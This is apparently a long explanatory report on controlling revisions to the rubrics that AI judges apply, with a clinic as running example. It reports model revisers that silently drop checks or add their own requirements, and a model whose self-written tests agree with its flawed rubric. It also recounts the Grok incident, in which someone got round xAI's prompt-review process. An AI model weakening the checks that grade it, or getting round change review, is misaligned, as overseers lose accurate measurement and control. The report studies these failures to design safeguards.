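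In 41 trials, the latest registry entry agreed with the publication, so a reader who compared the two would have missed the change, which was visible only in the older versions. Anyone who checks the clinic's April scores against the latest rubric in June can make the same mistake. Holst and colleagues add that the old versions are hard to access and read, and that peer reviewers consult the registry for only a minority of trials.

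Many of these changes were small. The researchers counted a change as minor if it only made an outcome's description more or less specific. Major changes, such as adding or dropping a primary outcome, occurred in 67 of the 292 trials. It was also difficult to judge whether a publication matched its registry entry, and two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46) before they discussed their differences. Some researchers may have reported a change in a separate paper on the trial's methods. Even so, 2 out of 161 is very low.

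Other trials have done better. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that researchers had changed the primary outcome in 19 of 87 registry entries for trials from early in the pandemic, and had justified 8 of those changes in the publication. The sample is small, but it suggests that near-total silence about changes isn't inevitable.

Researchers running a clinical trial may gain from leaving a changed outcome unmentioned, while the clinic's developer may just not think to tell the director about a change to the AI judge's criteria. In both cases, the reader has to know that a history exists, find it and compare its versions. If the clinic's dashboard reads the version stamps, it can automatically mark each change on the director's chart.

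## Testing a proposed revision before it takes effect

A mark on the director's chart shows that the third check changed on 1 April, but by then the judge is already using the new wording. To stop a harmful edit, the clinic has to test it before the judge uses it. Testing matters most when a language model proposes the edits, because a developer can ask one to look for gaps in the rubric every week at almost no cost.

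Asgari and colleagues measured how such reviews affect a rubric. They also compared four gates, which are tests that a proposed revision must pass before it takes effect.

### Reviews by a model without human labels

The researchers used their set of 108 security reports, 36 correct and 72 flawed. Twelve of the flawed reports left out a real weakness that the person who wrote the checks hadn't known about. These 12 test whether a rubric can fail a report for a reason its author didn't anticipate. The hand-written rubric caught none of them, though it caught all 60 of the other flawed reports.

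For comparison, the researchers made a label-taught rubric by having Claude Opus 5.5 revise the model-written draft that had passed only 5.6% of correct reports. Opus revised it once, after seeing 36 reports marked pass or fail beside the judge's verdicts. Opus could see from the marks that a report didn't have to recommend a fix, so it dropped that requirement. It also added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory. With the revised rubric, the judge passed 83.3% of correct reports and failed all the flawed ones. It passed all 12 correct reports from the four setups used for the revision, and 18 of 24 from the other eight.

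A model then reviewed each rubric for four rounds. It saw the inventories and checks but no reports or labels. It was instructed to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch.

| Reviser and limits | Hand-written rubric: correct passed | Label-taught rubric: unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 97.2% | 100% |
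| Opus, free to change anything (two runs) | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Sonnet, free | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku, free | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, may only delete or merge | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict because the revisers added requirements. After four rounds, Opus's version contained 13 checks that required advice on fixing problems, up from one. In the setup with the public payroll folder, three checks each failed every correct report. They required advice to close the folder, a mention that logging was also off on a second account, and a mention of a missing safeguard such as resource locks. The task didn't require any of this, though a thorough consultant might include it all. The revised rubric caught 91.7% of the unforeseen omissions, but that shows little because it failed nearly every report.

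The label-taught rubric became too lenient about omissions because the revisers removed or narrowed its open question. Opus deleted the question in nearly every setup. In its change note for the payroll setup, Opus wrote that the question was "vague" and hinted at weaknesses in credentials and keys that didn't exist. The omitted weakness was of that kind (access keys that nobody had changed in 400 days), but it appeared only in a version of the inventory that Opus never received. Sonnet turned the question into a list of the items it expected. In several setups, Haiku rewrote the question to tell the judge to say Yes unless the report omitted one named item.

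The judge still caught the other 60 flawed reports after each of these revisions, so a test set containing only anticipated flaws would have shown no loss.

Limiting the reviser to deleting and merging checks avoided both problems. It also shortened the hand-written rubric from 6 checks per setup to 4, and the label-taught rubric from an average of 7.9 to 5.8. A reviser that can't add requirements can't introduce its own standards for a good report, though it could still delete an important check.

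### The same reviews on human-labelled data

The researchers repeated the reviews on RAGTruth and SummEdits, whose labels come from human annotators, not the researchers. They taught a rubric with some of the labels and tested it on the remaining items.

On RAGTruth, teaching raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of unfaithful ones caught fell slightly, from 91.1% to 89.3%. After one round of review by Opus, 46.4% of faithful responses passed. The annotators had tolerated small errors in side details, and the taught rubric allowed them too. Opus removed the allowance, writing that wrong numbers or dates "in minor details are still unfaithful". On SummEdits, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9% after one round and was 58.8% after two.

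Opus's position on misquoted dates was defensible but differed from the annotators', and without labels Opus had no way to detect the difference.

Deleting and merging did less harm here too, but wasn't entirely safe. On RAGTruth, 69.6% of faithful responses still passed. On SummEdits, the figure dropped from 78.4% to 70.6%, perhaps because the merged checks were longer and combined more requirements. Four fewer of the 51 summaries passed, so the drop could also be due to chance.

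Other evidence suggests that a model's edits can be less damaging. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had Opus clarify the parts of a rubric on which five judges from three companies disagreed, again without human labels. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement met the criteria the researchers had set in advance. When Opus instead rewrote each rubric once, with no information about disagreements, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets.

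Two features of that experiment may explain why nothing collapsed. The instructions barred Opus from adding new requirements, much as the delete-only rule did. On two of the three datasets, the judges also scored each quality separately, so one unwanted demand could lower a score without making the whole output fail. For the clinic, the result also suggests that agreement between judges is a poor test of a revision, because three judge models that agree more after an edit may all have settled on a reading that the physicians don't share.

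### Tests that a model writes for itself

A developer could ask the model to write test cases along with the rubric. Asgari and colleagues tried this on the same model-written draft. The model wrote 72 reports and labeled which ones should pass, a judge graded them, and the model revised the rubric wherever the grades and labels differed. The grades matched the labels on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, but after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the genuinely correct reports.

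The model's "good" reports all met its own standard and included advice on fixing problems. The rubric required that advice, so the tests shared the rubric's mistake and could not expose it. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the share that passed to more than 80%.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on language models that apply legal eligibility rules, describes a better source of test cases. Experts write each case as facts about an applicant and the correct outcome, and they include awkward cases in which one exception overrides another. The team keeps these cases from one version of the rules to the next, so that a rewrite can't break a previously correct case without anyone noticing. The paper concedes that the suite covers only the situations the experts think of, and the omissions they don't foresee can matter a lot.

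Human labels can also improve a rubric directly. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added background information and three human-scored essays to a rubric for grading school essays. GPT-4o's agreement with people on how well one set of essays was organised rose from 0.497 to 0.544, but Llama 3.1's fell from 0.547 to 0.529. An edit that helps one model can slightly harm another, so the clinic should test the new rubric with the judge model that will apply it.

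### Credit and blame for each check

Testing the whole rubric may show that a revision is harmful without showing which edit is responsible. Counting the outputs that fail each check doesn't identify the edit either, because a flawed output that fails three checks would be counted three times.

Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed output equally among the checks it failed. The equal split follows from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. The method considers every order in which the checks could be added, one at a time, to an empty rubric. In each order, the output passes until the first check it fails is added, and that check is responsible for the failure. A check's share is the fraction of all orders in which it is responsible.

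Write F for the set of checks that answered No on the output, and |F| for how many there are. A check outside F never changes the verdict, so its share is 0. Each check in F is equally likely to come first among them, so its share is

1 / |F|

For each failed output, the checks receive shares that add up to 1. A check's credit is the sum of its shares over flawed outputs, and its blame is the sum over correct ones. Total credit therefore equals the number of flawed outputs caught, and total blame equals the number of correct outputs wrongly failed. This holds only when an output must meet every check to pass. The calculation uses only the judge's saved answers and one pass or fail label per output, so it needs no new grading.

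The paper illustrates the method with four checks and five outputs:

| Output | Label | Checks answering No | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Flawed | A | A: 1 |
| R2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B: 1/2 each |
| R3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D: 1/3 each |
| R4 | Correct | D | D: 1 (blame) |
| R5 | Correct | None | None |

Check A has a credit of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and B has 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83. C and D have about 0.33 each, and D also has a blame of 1. The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed outputs the checks caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of correct outputs they failed.

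The next step is to delete the checks one at a time. Without A, R1 passes because no other check failed it. That makes R1 a unique catch for A, so A must stay. Deleting B changes no verdict, even though its credit is more than half of A's, because A still fails R2, and C and D still fail R3. A check should therefore be kept only if it has a unique catch, however much credit it shares with others. Without D, the rubric still catches R3 and no longer fails R4, so deleting D is an improvement.

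These conclusions apply to one deletion at a time. The team can safely delete any one of B, C and D, but R3 passes if it deletes all three. The team therefore has to recalculate after every deletion. In the experiments, the researchers recalculated only between rounds of review, so a rule that protects only unique catches could have let a reviser delete all three checks in one round.

Blame can also be split between checks. In the payroll setup after Opus's four rounds, the three overly strict checks each failed all three correct reports, so each check gets a third of the blame for each report, for a total of 3 × 1/3 = 1. Deleting just one of these checks would not make any of the reports pass, because the other two would still fail them.

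Across all the security experiments, the revisers deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had a unique catch and 2 had any blame. Deleting only 2 checks with blame is less damning than it looks, because the hand-written rubric wrongly failed only one correct report, so few of the original checks had any blame. Deleting the 78 checks with a unique catch didn't necessarily lose 78 catches, since a reviser could merge a check into another or write a replacement that caught the same report. Still, a reviser that understood what the checks were for should have deleted far fewer of them.

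A credit of zero means only that no labelled output exercised the check. If none of the clinic's labelled replies contains a wrong dose, the second check will have no credit, and deleting it will look harmless.

### Four gates

The researchers applied four gates to the ten series of reviews in which the reviser could do more than delete and merge. Software first compared the old and new rubrics by text similarity. It treated a new check that resembled an old one as a rewrite, a new check with no counterpart as an addition, and an old check with no counterpart as a deletion. The researchers scored the rubrics that passed on the eight setups they hadn't used for teaching.

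The regression test accepts or rejects a revision as a whole. The judge grades 36 labelled reports from the other four setups with the new rubric. The test accepts the revision if the number of correct reports passed and the number of flawed reports caught each fall by no more than one, and if the judge still catches every unforeseen omission it caught before. In nine of the ten series, the test rejected both revisions it examined, which left the original rubric in place. In the tenth, it accepted a revision by Sonnet that changed no verdict on the four setups. But on the other eight setups, that revision cut the share of correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8%.

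The freeze needs no labels when a revision arrives. It stops a reviser from deleting or rewording any check that came from a person or from labelled examples, and it blocks any new check that fails more than half of all reports in its setup. With the open question frozen, the label-taught rubric kept catching every unforeseen omission. But a harmful new check can still get through if it fails only a minority of reports. Haiku added several such checks to the hand-written rubric, and the share of correct reports passed fell to 83.3%.

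The credit-and-blame test is applied to each edit separately. It blocks deleting a check that catches a flawed report no other check catches, adding a check that wrongly fails any correct report, and rewriting a check so that it wrongly fails an additional correct report or loses a catch that only it made. To keep the scoring fair, the researchers hid each report's own label from the test and used the labels of the other reports in the same setup. The test kept the hand-written rubric from becoming much stricter, and 83.3% to 100% of correct reports passed. But it failed to protect the open question, because each setup had only one unforeseen omission, and hiding its label removed the only evidence that the question caught anything. The label-taught rubric then caught only 25% to 50% of these omissions.

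The fourth gate combines the credit-and-blame test with the freeze. The label-taught rubric still caught all the unforeseen omissions, and the hand-written one passed between 91.7% and 95.8% of correct reports. Nine of the ten series stayed within 5 points of their starting quality. In the exception, Sonnet had rewritten the open question so heavily that the software classified it as an addition. The question wrongly failed one correct report in a setup, but received no blame because that report's label was hidden. The share of correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

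When Haiku or Opus replaced the judge in two of the series, the combined gate's results stayed within 6 points of each judge's starting values. But every judge, rubric writer and reviser in these experiments was a Claude model. A reviser from another company might drift towards something other than advice on fixing problems.

The comparison also gives the combined gate an advantage, because that gate used labels from the same setups the researchers scored it on, while the regression test used labels from four other setups. The comparison on the human-labelled datasets is fairer, because all the gates used the same labels and the researchers scored them on separate items. Each cell gives the share of good outputs passed, followed by the share of bad outputs caught.

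| Gate | RAGTruth: label-taught rubric, free review | RAGTruth: label-taught rubric, same number of checks | RAGTruth: model-written rubric, free review | SummEdits: label-taught rubric, free review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 71.4 / 89.3 | 71.4 / 89.3 | 42.9 / 91.1 | 78.4 / 81.6 |
| No gate | 48.2 / 94.6 | 51.8 / 92.9 | 35.7 / 98.2 | 58.8 / 85.7 |
| Regression test | 71.4 / 89.3 | 71.4 / 89.3 | 42.9 / 91.1 | 58.8 / 85.7 |
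| Freeze | 53.6 / 94.6 | 53.6 / 89.3 | 35.7 / 98.2 | 62.7 / 85.7 |
| Credit and blame | 58.9 / 83.9 | 85.7 / 92.9 | 35.7 / 96.4 | 64.7 / 85.7 |
| Combined | 71.4 / 91.1 | 71.4 / 89.3 | 35.7 / 96.4 | 68.6 / 85.7 |

On RAGTruth, the simple regression test did as well as or better than the combined gate in two of the three columns and was within 2 points of it in the third. The model-written rubric had no checks for the combined gate to freeze, and using the gate did not increase the number of faithful responses that passed.

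On SummEdits, the regression test completely failed to catch the harm. The revision lost only one good summary among the labelled items, which was within the limit, but it lost ten of the 51 in the separate set. The researchers had used the labelled items to teach the rubric, so it was unusually good on them. The combined gate recovered about half of the loss. It couldn't recover more because the annotators' standard was often expressed in a single clause of a check, such as an allowance for "a reasonable reading" of a conversation, and the software could fail to recognise a check as label-taught if most of its wording came from the original draft. The clinic's third check has the same weakness, since version 2 differs from version 1 only by the clause "given this patient's medicines and conditions".

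The freeze can also block improvements. When Opus revised the label-taught RAGTruth rubric without changing the number of checks, the credit-and-blame test accepted rewrites that raised the share of faithful responses passed from 71.4% to 85.7% and caught more unfaithful ones. The combined gate rejected these rewrites because they touched frozen checks. Any gate can keep a rubric at its starting quality by rejecting every change, so these experiments show much more about preventing harm than about recognising a better rubric. The researchers published full results for only one series that started from the hand-written rubric. In that series, the combined gate left the rubric's ability to catch unforeseen omissions unchanged.

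It can also make a rubric longer. For the payroll setup, it kept all six hand-written checks and accepted six of Opus's, with some overlap between them. None of the new checks wrongly failed a labelled report, but each adds a risk of wrongly failing an unlabelled one.

### What an approver can learn from a passed test

Suppose the clinic's developer proposes a new wording for the third check, and all 50 good replies in the anchor set still pass. If the new wording wrongly failed 6% of good replies, all 50 would pass only about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). The lead physician can therefore be fairly confident that the new wording wrongly fails fewer than 6% of good replies, provided the 50 replies resemble the ones patients get. She can't tell from this result how the check treats kinds of reply that the set lacks. Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw,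 so that protecting a check doesn't depend on a single reply.

The physician also needs to know how many versions the developer tried. Suppose the clinic tests each revision on 20 good replies and accepts it if it fails at most one. A revision that wrongly fails 15% of good replies has about an 18% chance of getting through. If the developer tries five equally bad revisions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 62%, assuming their results are independent, and the physician would see only the one that passed.

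Repeatedly tuning a judge on the same items can inflate its measured agreement with human graders. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) adjusted a judge's prompt until its grades matched human grades more closely on 540 texts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model used for tuning, agreement was 0.555 on those texts but only 0.350 on 108 texts they had set aside. With the same prompt, Kimi K3, which they hadn't used for tuning, scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second. The 0.555 figure alone would have made the DeepSeek judge look much better than it was.

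The clinic should therefore keep some labelled replies away from anyone who writes or revises the rubric. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) observes that systems for building AI judges rarely make this separation. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. A small clinic could collect that many for common kinds of reply, but perhaps not for rare ones.

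Good agreement on separate data can hide a bias that matters for a particular comparison. Kochelka and colleagues studied whether models describe false facts less faithfully than true ones. On a 5-point scale, the difference was 0.177 in DeepSeek's scores and 0.049 in Kimi's, for the same texts. If the clinic's judge were slightly harsher on short replies, it could agree well with the physicians overall and still make a new, terser version of the assistant look worse. A test that compares only overall pass rates wouldn't reveal this. Passing in one subject also doesn't guarantee passing in another. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits passed standard validation but still shifted a judge's preferences in a different domain.

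All these tests also depend on the labels being correct. When the clinic's physicians decided that replies to patients on blood thinners must mention head injuries, the anchor set still contained replies that they had earlier marked as good but that lacked this warning. A new check for the warning would fail those replies, so the credit-and-blame test would reject the check even though it does what the physicians want. The physicians have to relabel the affected anchors before the developer runs the test.

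## Human approval and review by domain experts

Only a physician can decide that the anchors on head injuries need new labels. Tests can't make this kind of decision, so it helps to specify who should.

Changing a rubric involves four jobs: proposing the new wording, testing it on labelled replies, judging whether it fits the subject, and accepting responsibility for putting it into use. When the clinic's developer weakened the third check in March, he proposed the edit, but nobody did the other three jobs. A language model can propose edits and software can run the tests, but judging whether the wording is medically right takes a physician. Responsibility has to rest with a person who can refuse the change and will still be there to answer for it. At the clinic, the lead physician judges the wording and accepts responsibility, though the medical director could accept responsibility instead.

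### What an expert notices and what she misses

Tests can catch errors only on the cases they include. Suppose none of the clinic's 100 anchors comes from a pregnant patient. A rubric that lets the assistant recommend ibuprofen in late pregnancy, when the drug can harm the baby, would pass every test. A physician who reads the four checks might well ask about pregnancy. Outdated guidance is just as hard to detect with tests. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller, old anchors that recommend the previous maximum are still labeled "good".

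In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked dietitians and language models, among others, to write criteria for the same answers about nutrition. One answer about losing weight recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling. A dietitian added a criterion against both because they can be harmful, while the models' criteria included no such objection.

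An expert who approves a rubric only by reading it can't see how the judge will apply it. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that two AI judges applied the same instruction very differently. The experiment replayed 378 player actions from an exercise modelled on war games, in which a referee decides whether each action succeeds. The player states the odds of success, a rulebook converts them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome. In one arrangement, an AI referee could adjust the rulebook's number where the player's argument warranted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the number in 92.9% of its rulings, and Claude Opus 5 in 16.4%.

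The referees were also less consistent when they had more freedom. A second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Opus and 6.1% for Gemini when they adjusted the rulebook's number, but 15.9% and 13.5% when they set the number themselves. Epstein measured how much rulings changed but could not tell which were right. The paper also doesn't show that rubric grading behaves like this game. If it does, a physician who accepts "names appropriate warning signs" in place of a fixed list is probably also accepting a less consistent judge, although nothing in the criterion's wording indicates this.

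The lead physician therefore needs the replies whose verdicts change as well as the two wordings.

### Approving a text and labelling outputs

An expert can approve criteria by reading the rubric and accepting its wording. She can also grade outputs herself and let someone else adjust the rubric until the judge's grades match hers.

In *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers from Google's Chrome for Developers, experts first write a strict rubric. They then mark 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and write a reason for each. The team measures how well the experts agree, and if kappa is below 0.61, it revises the rubric to cover the samples they disagreed on. The judge then grades the same samples with the experts' rubric. If its verdicts differ too much from theirs, the team reads the judge's reasons and edits its instructions and rubric until agreement reaches the target.

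Those last edits change a text that the experts had agreed on, and the guide has no step for them to reread it. However, the guide ends with a test on 15 to 20 new samples that experts have labelled, which gives them an indirect say in the result.

*Align LLM judges with human feedback*, from the data and AI company Databricks, describes a process in which experts needn't see the judge's instructions. They correct the judge's verdicts, ideally with reasons, and software creates a new judge from the corrections. Ten corrected outputs are enough to run the process, though Databricks recommends 50 to 100. The sample code registers the new judge for production use as soon as the software creates it, and only then compares it with the old one. Databricks claims the process improves agreement with people by 30 to 50 percent, but doesn't describe the tests behind the figure.

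The experts have approved verdicts on a few dozen outputs, and the developer who ran the software has accepted the new instructions, perhaps without reading them. There may be nobody with medical training who has read the instructions that the AI judge will apply in its next thousand verdicts.

There is still a good argument for working from labels. People often recognise a bad reply before they can say what is wrong with it, so EvalGen relies on users' grades. Szymanski and colleagues also found that participants struggled to turn their reactions into clear statements. The label-taught security rubric showed that labels can convey a standard.

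Many different criteria can fit the same labels. Suppose the physicians fail six replies that leave out signs of bleeding, and all six are also short. Software could add the check "gives at least four sentences of safety advice", which would match every label. A physician would remove that check on reading it. If a random sample of 50 includes no patients on blood thinners, the physicians' labels give no information about them.

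Both guides also offer a shortcut that saves time but weakens the labels. Chrome for Developers suggests having a model draft the labels and reasons for experts to correct, and in Databricks' process the judge grades first. A tired physician may accept a plausible verdict that she wouldn't have given herself. At the least, she should grade some of the replies before she sees the judge's answer, and she should read the final text before it takes effect.

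### One expert or a panel

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Hamel Husain, a consultant who says he has helped over 30 companies set up their evaluations, argues for a single "principal domain expert". He writes that most organisations have one or two people whose judgement is crucial to the product, such as the psychologist behind a mental health assistant. That person marks each output as pass or fail and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. Relying on one person keeps the verdicts consistent, and writing critiques reveals expectations the expert couldn't have listed beforehand. Husain calls it "a recipe for disaster" when developers act as the expert themselves or pick a convenient substitute such as their boss.

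Chrome for Developers accepts starting with one expert but warns that the judge will inherit that person's biases. It prefers an odd number of experts, at least three, so that a majority vote always decides between pass and fail.

How much difference a panel would make depends on how often experts disagree, and physicians disagree often. HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. It also cites OpenAI's figures, in which agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model OpenAI used as a grader.

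The 22.5% disagreement rate makes the physicians' agreement look stronger than it was, because 77% of all the verdicts were "met". Two physicians who answered at random in those proportions would disagree only about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians' kappa is therefore roughly 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.354), far below the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers requires before a team may continue.

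Its remedy for a low kappa is a less vague rubric, which may help less than hoped. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Consistently strict or lenient physicians weren't the main cause either, since the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians split more often when information was missing. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where other physicians had found no uncertainty. Where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as where there was no uncertainty. These categories accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

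If two of the clinic's physicians disagree about a reply, it is worth finding out what each could see of the patient's record before anyone rewrites the check.

Some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would not repeat their own grades. No one in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure this, but they cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells (atypia) and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If grading replies is similar, a single principal expert is less consistent than Husain assumes. Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the samples a week later. With 50 samples, that is five replies, too few to measure anything but gross inconsistency.

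A panel averages such wobbles out. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated medical advice from AI models and from doctors. The reliability of their average rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.748 for instructions on how to take a medicine to 0.940 for Western diagnosis. Those figures describe the average of five people. The reliability of one expert's ratings, r₁, follows from the panel's, r₅, by a standard formula:

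r₁ = r₅ / (5 − 4r₅)

This gives about 0.37 for the instructions and 0.76 for the diagnosis. A clinic that relied on the 0.748 figure and then hired one expert would get much less than it expected.

Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the experts share, though, and a vote can overrule the one person who is right. For example, four general practitioners could outvote the only haematologist on a question about warfarin. Husain's advice can be reconciled with the evidence for panels, because setting the standard and measuring it reliably are different tasks. Two or three physicians can label replies separately and discuss the ones they disagree on. The lead physician then decides, and the clinic keeps the individual labels so that later readers can see where the standard was disputed.

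### Criteria written before and after reading outputs

Szymanski and colleagues studied whom to consult and when to consult experts. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor, and they gave the same tasks to five language models. For each of three tasks, participants first read only the prompt and wrote criteria for a good answer, which took about 10 minutes. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three answers written by models and revising or adding to their criteria.

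Experts, lay people and models wrote different kinds of criteria. One dietitian required a recommended cereal to contain less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre. Lay people asked for plain language, clear layout and affordable food. The models' criteria mostly restated the task, such as one requiring a response to offer "clear, actionable dietary advice" to the patient in the prompt. Sometimes a model's criterion contradicted an expert's. After reading the answers, one model wrote a criterion requiring an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian asked that the term "glycemic index" not appear.

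Reading the answers also changed what the experts wrote about. When the dietitians had only the prompt, they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but they wrote an average of 4.2 after seeing answers. The average number of criteria requiring the assistant to ask follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. All the groups began to ask for features that the answers happened to have. For example, when one answer opened with a verdict on the cereal, a dietitian made that a requirement.

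This looks like the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues described, but Szymanski and colleagues doubt that it is. The experts may have discovered something about good answers, or they may have fitted their criteria too closely to three particular answers, as a model can overfit its training data. Szymanski and colleagues' study can't distinguish these explanations because everyone saw the same three answers. An experiment could distinguish them by giving two groups of experts different samples. If both groups ended up with similar new criteria, they would have learned something about the task, but if each group's criteria reflected its own sample, the drift would mostly be a reaction to that sample. A simpler test for the clinic is for a physician who adds a check after reading March's replies to see whether it also fails any of April's replies that she would reject herself.

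Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and return later, if the budget allows, to look for errors and omissions. Lay people would contribute during usability tests, and models would draft basic checks and help with wording. In Husain's method, the expert critiques outputs first, and the criteria come from those critiques. Nobody has compared the two approaches. The workflow that Szymanski and colleagues recommend is untested, and their study didn't examine whether any group's criteria made a judge more accurate. They also used models from 2024 with deliberately simple prompts, so current models may write better criteria.

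Still, writing the criteria first takes a physician only ten minutes and records what she wanted before the assistant's usual responses influenced her. If she later changes her mind, the clinic can at least see the change.

### Auditors who did not write the rubric

If dietitians, lay people and models write such different criteria, scores must depend partly on who wrote the rubric. Epstein takes this point from Stephen Downes-Martin, a writer on war games, who argues that the referee is the dominant player because everyone else must accept the referee's version of events. Epstein argues that the judge model and the rubric's writer share that position in an AI evaluation, and that evaluations report neither as a source of variance.

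Epstein's experiment varied the referee and the method but not the author, so it doesn't show how much depends on the author. The gap between the hand-written and model-written security rubrics suggests that the author can make a very large difference, though one of the two rubric authors knew which flaws to look for. The clinic could measure this difference for its own checks by having two physicians write them independently and grading the same 200 replies with both sets.

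Epstein proposes an audit in which someone who didn't write the rubric checks a sample of the judge's rulings. An evaluation would then report the sample size, who checked the sample and how often they disagreed with the judge. The idea is still untested. Epstein's own paper included no such audit, but Epstein plans a blind one of 40 rulings.

A sample of that size would find common faults but could easily miss rare ones. An audit also depends on the auditor's independent judgment. If the lead physician wrote the third check, she will tend to judge replies by what she meant it to say, and a colleague new to the rubric is more likely to notice that it leaves out pregnancy. Husain counts it as an advantage that experts who help shape an AI product are more likely to approve of it, but that tendency is a reason to choose an auditor who didn't help shape it.

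### Evidence from software on whether approval works

Nobody appears to have measured how many harmful rubric edits a human approver stops. The closest evidence comes from software development, where many companies send changes for approval to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote them.

Evidence from software change approval is discouraging. DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software, found no evidence that more formal, external reviews go with fewer failed changes. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, such reviews slow teams down, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches carry more risk. People far removed from a change may also not understand what it will do. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of firms' major technology changes, which found that boards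 approved over 90% of the changes they saw and that some boards hadn't rejected a single change in 2019.

A high approval rate is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems. Suppose the clinic's developers propose 50 edits in a year, 5 of them harmful, and the tests stop 4 of those. The lead physician then sees 46 edits, of which 1 is harmful. She would approve 98% of them if she judged every edit correctly, and 100% if she signed them all without reading them. The clinic would learn more from the reasons she gives, or from giving her, without warning, an edit it knows is bad.

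DORA still recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. *The New Change Management*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, similarly reports that good change management was associated with better system availability, but sending every change to a board was not.

These are correlations, and organisations with fragile systems may have set up boards because their changes kept failing. It is also uncertain whether the findings apply to rubrics. When a software change breaks a website, users complain and the team quickly finds and undoes it. A rubric that has become too lenient produces better scores, so the mistake is easier to miss and a check beforehand is more valuable than in DORA's setting. But an approver who has never seen the judge at work is in the same position as the remote board, since she can't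 tell what the new wording will do.

The lead physician knows the medicine but not the code, so another developer is the better reviewer for edits to the code that reads the judge's answers. She is the colleague who understands edits to the warning signs. DORA's case for peer review supports asking her to review those edits, but it doesn't support sending them to a committee that meets every six weeks.

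### A review rule that somebody bypassed

A review process protects a prompt only if people can't bypass it. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's account, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. and "circumvented" the company's review process for such changes. A chatbot's instructions are the same kind of text as a judge's criteria, so the criteria could be changed in the same way. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company undid the edit. xAI, the only source for how the failure happened, never said who was responsible or how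 the edit got past the review.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the "white genocide" incident in May, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and began publishing its prompts. In July, Grok produced antisemitic replies, which xAI partly blamed on a sentence in Grok's prompt. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this sentence was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand.

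A written rule that edits need approval is therefore weaker than a system that blocks unapproved rubrics from loading. The clinic could have its grading software compare the rubric's hash with that of the version the lead physician approved, and stop if they differ. An administrator could still switch the comparison off, but that would be a second deliberate act, and the system could record it.

People noticed the edit to Grok within a day because thousands were reading its replies. Few people read an AI judge's verdicts one by one, so a similar edit to a judge could go unnoticed for much longer.

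### Approval as responsibility

Defenders of approval can accept most of this and still argue that approval does more than catch mistakes. DORA itself cites a common regulatory requirement, segregation of duties, under which someone other than the author must approve a change so that no one person controls a process from end to end. Compliance managers also need evidence that somebody authorised each change. Peer review can meet both needs if the team's software records who approved each change.

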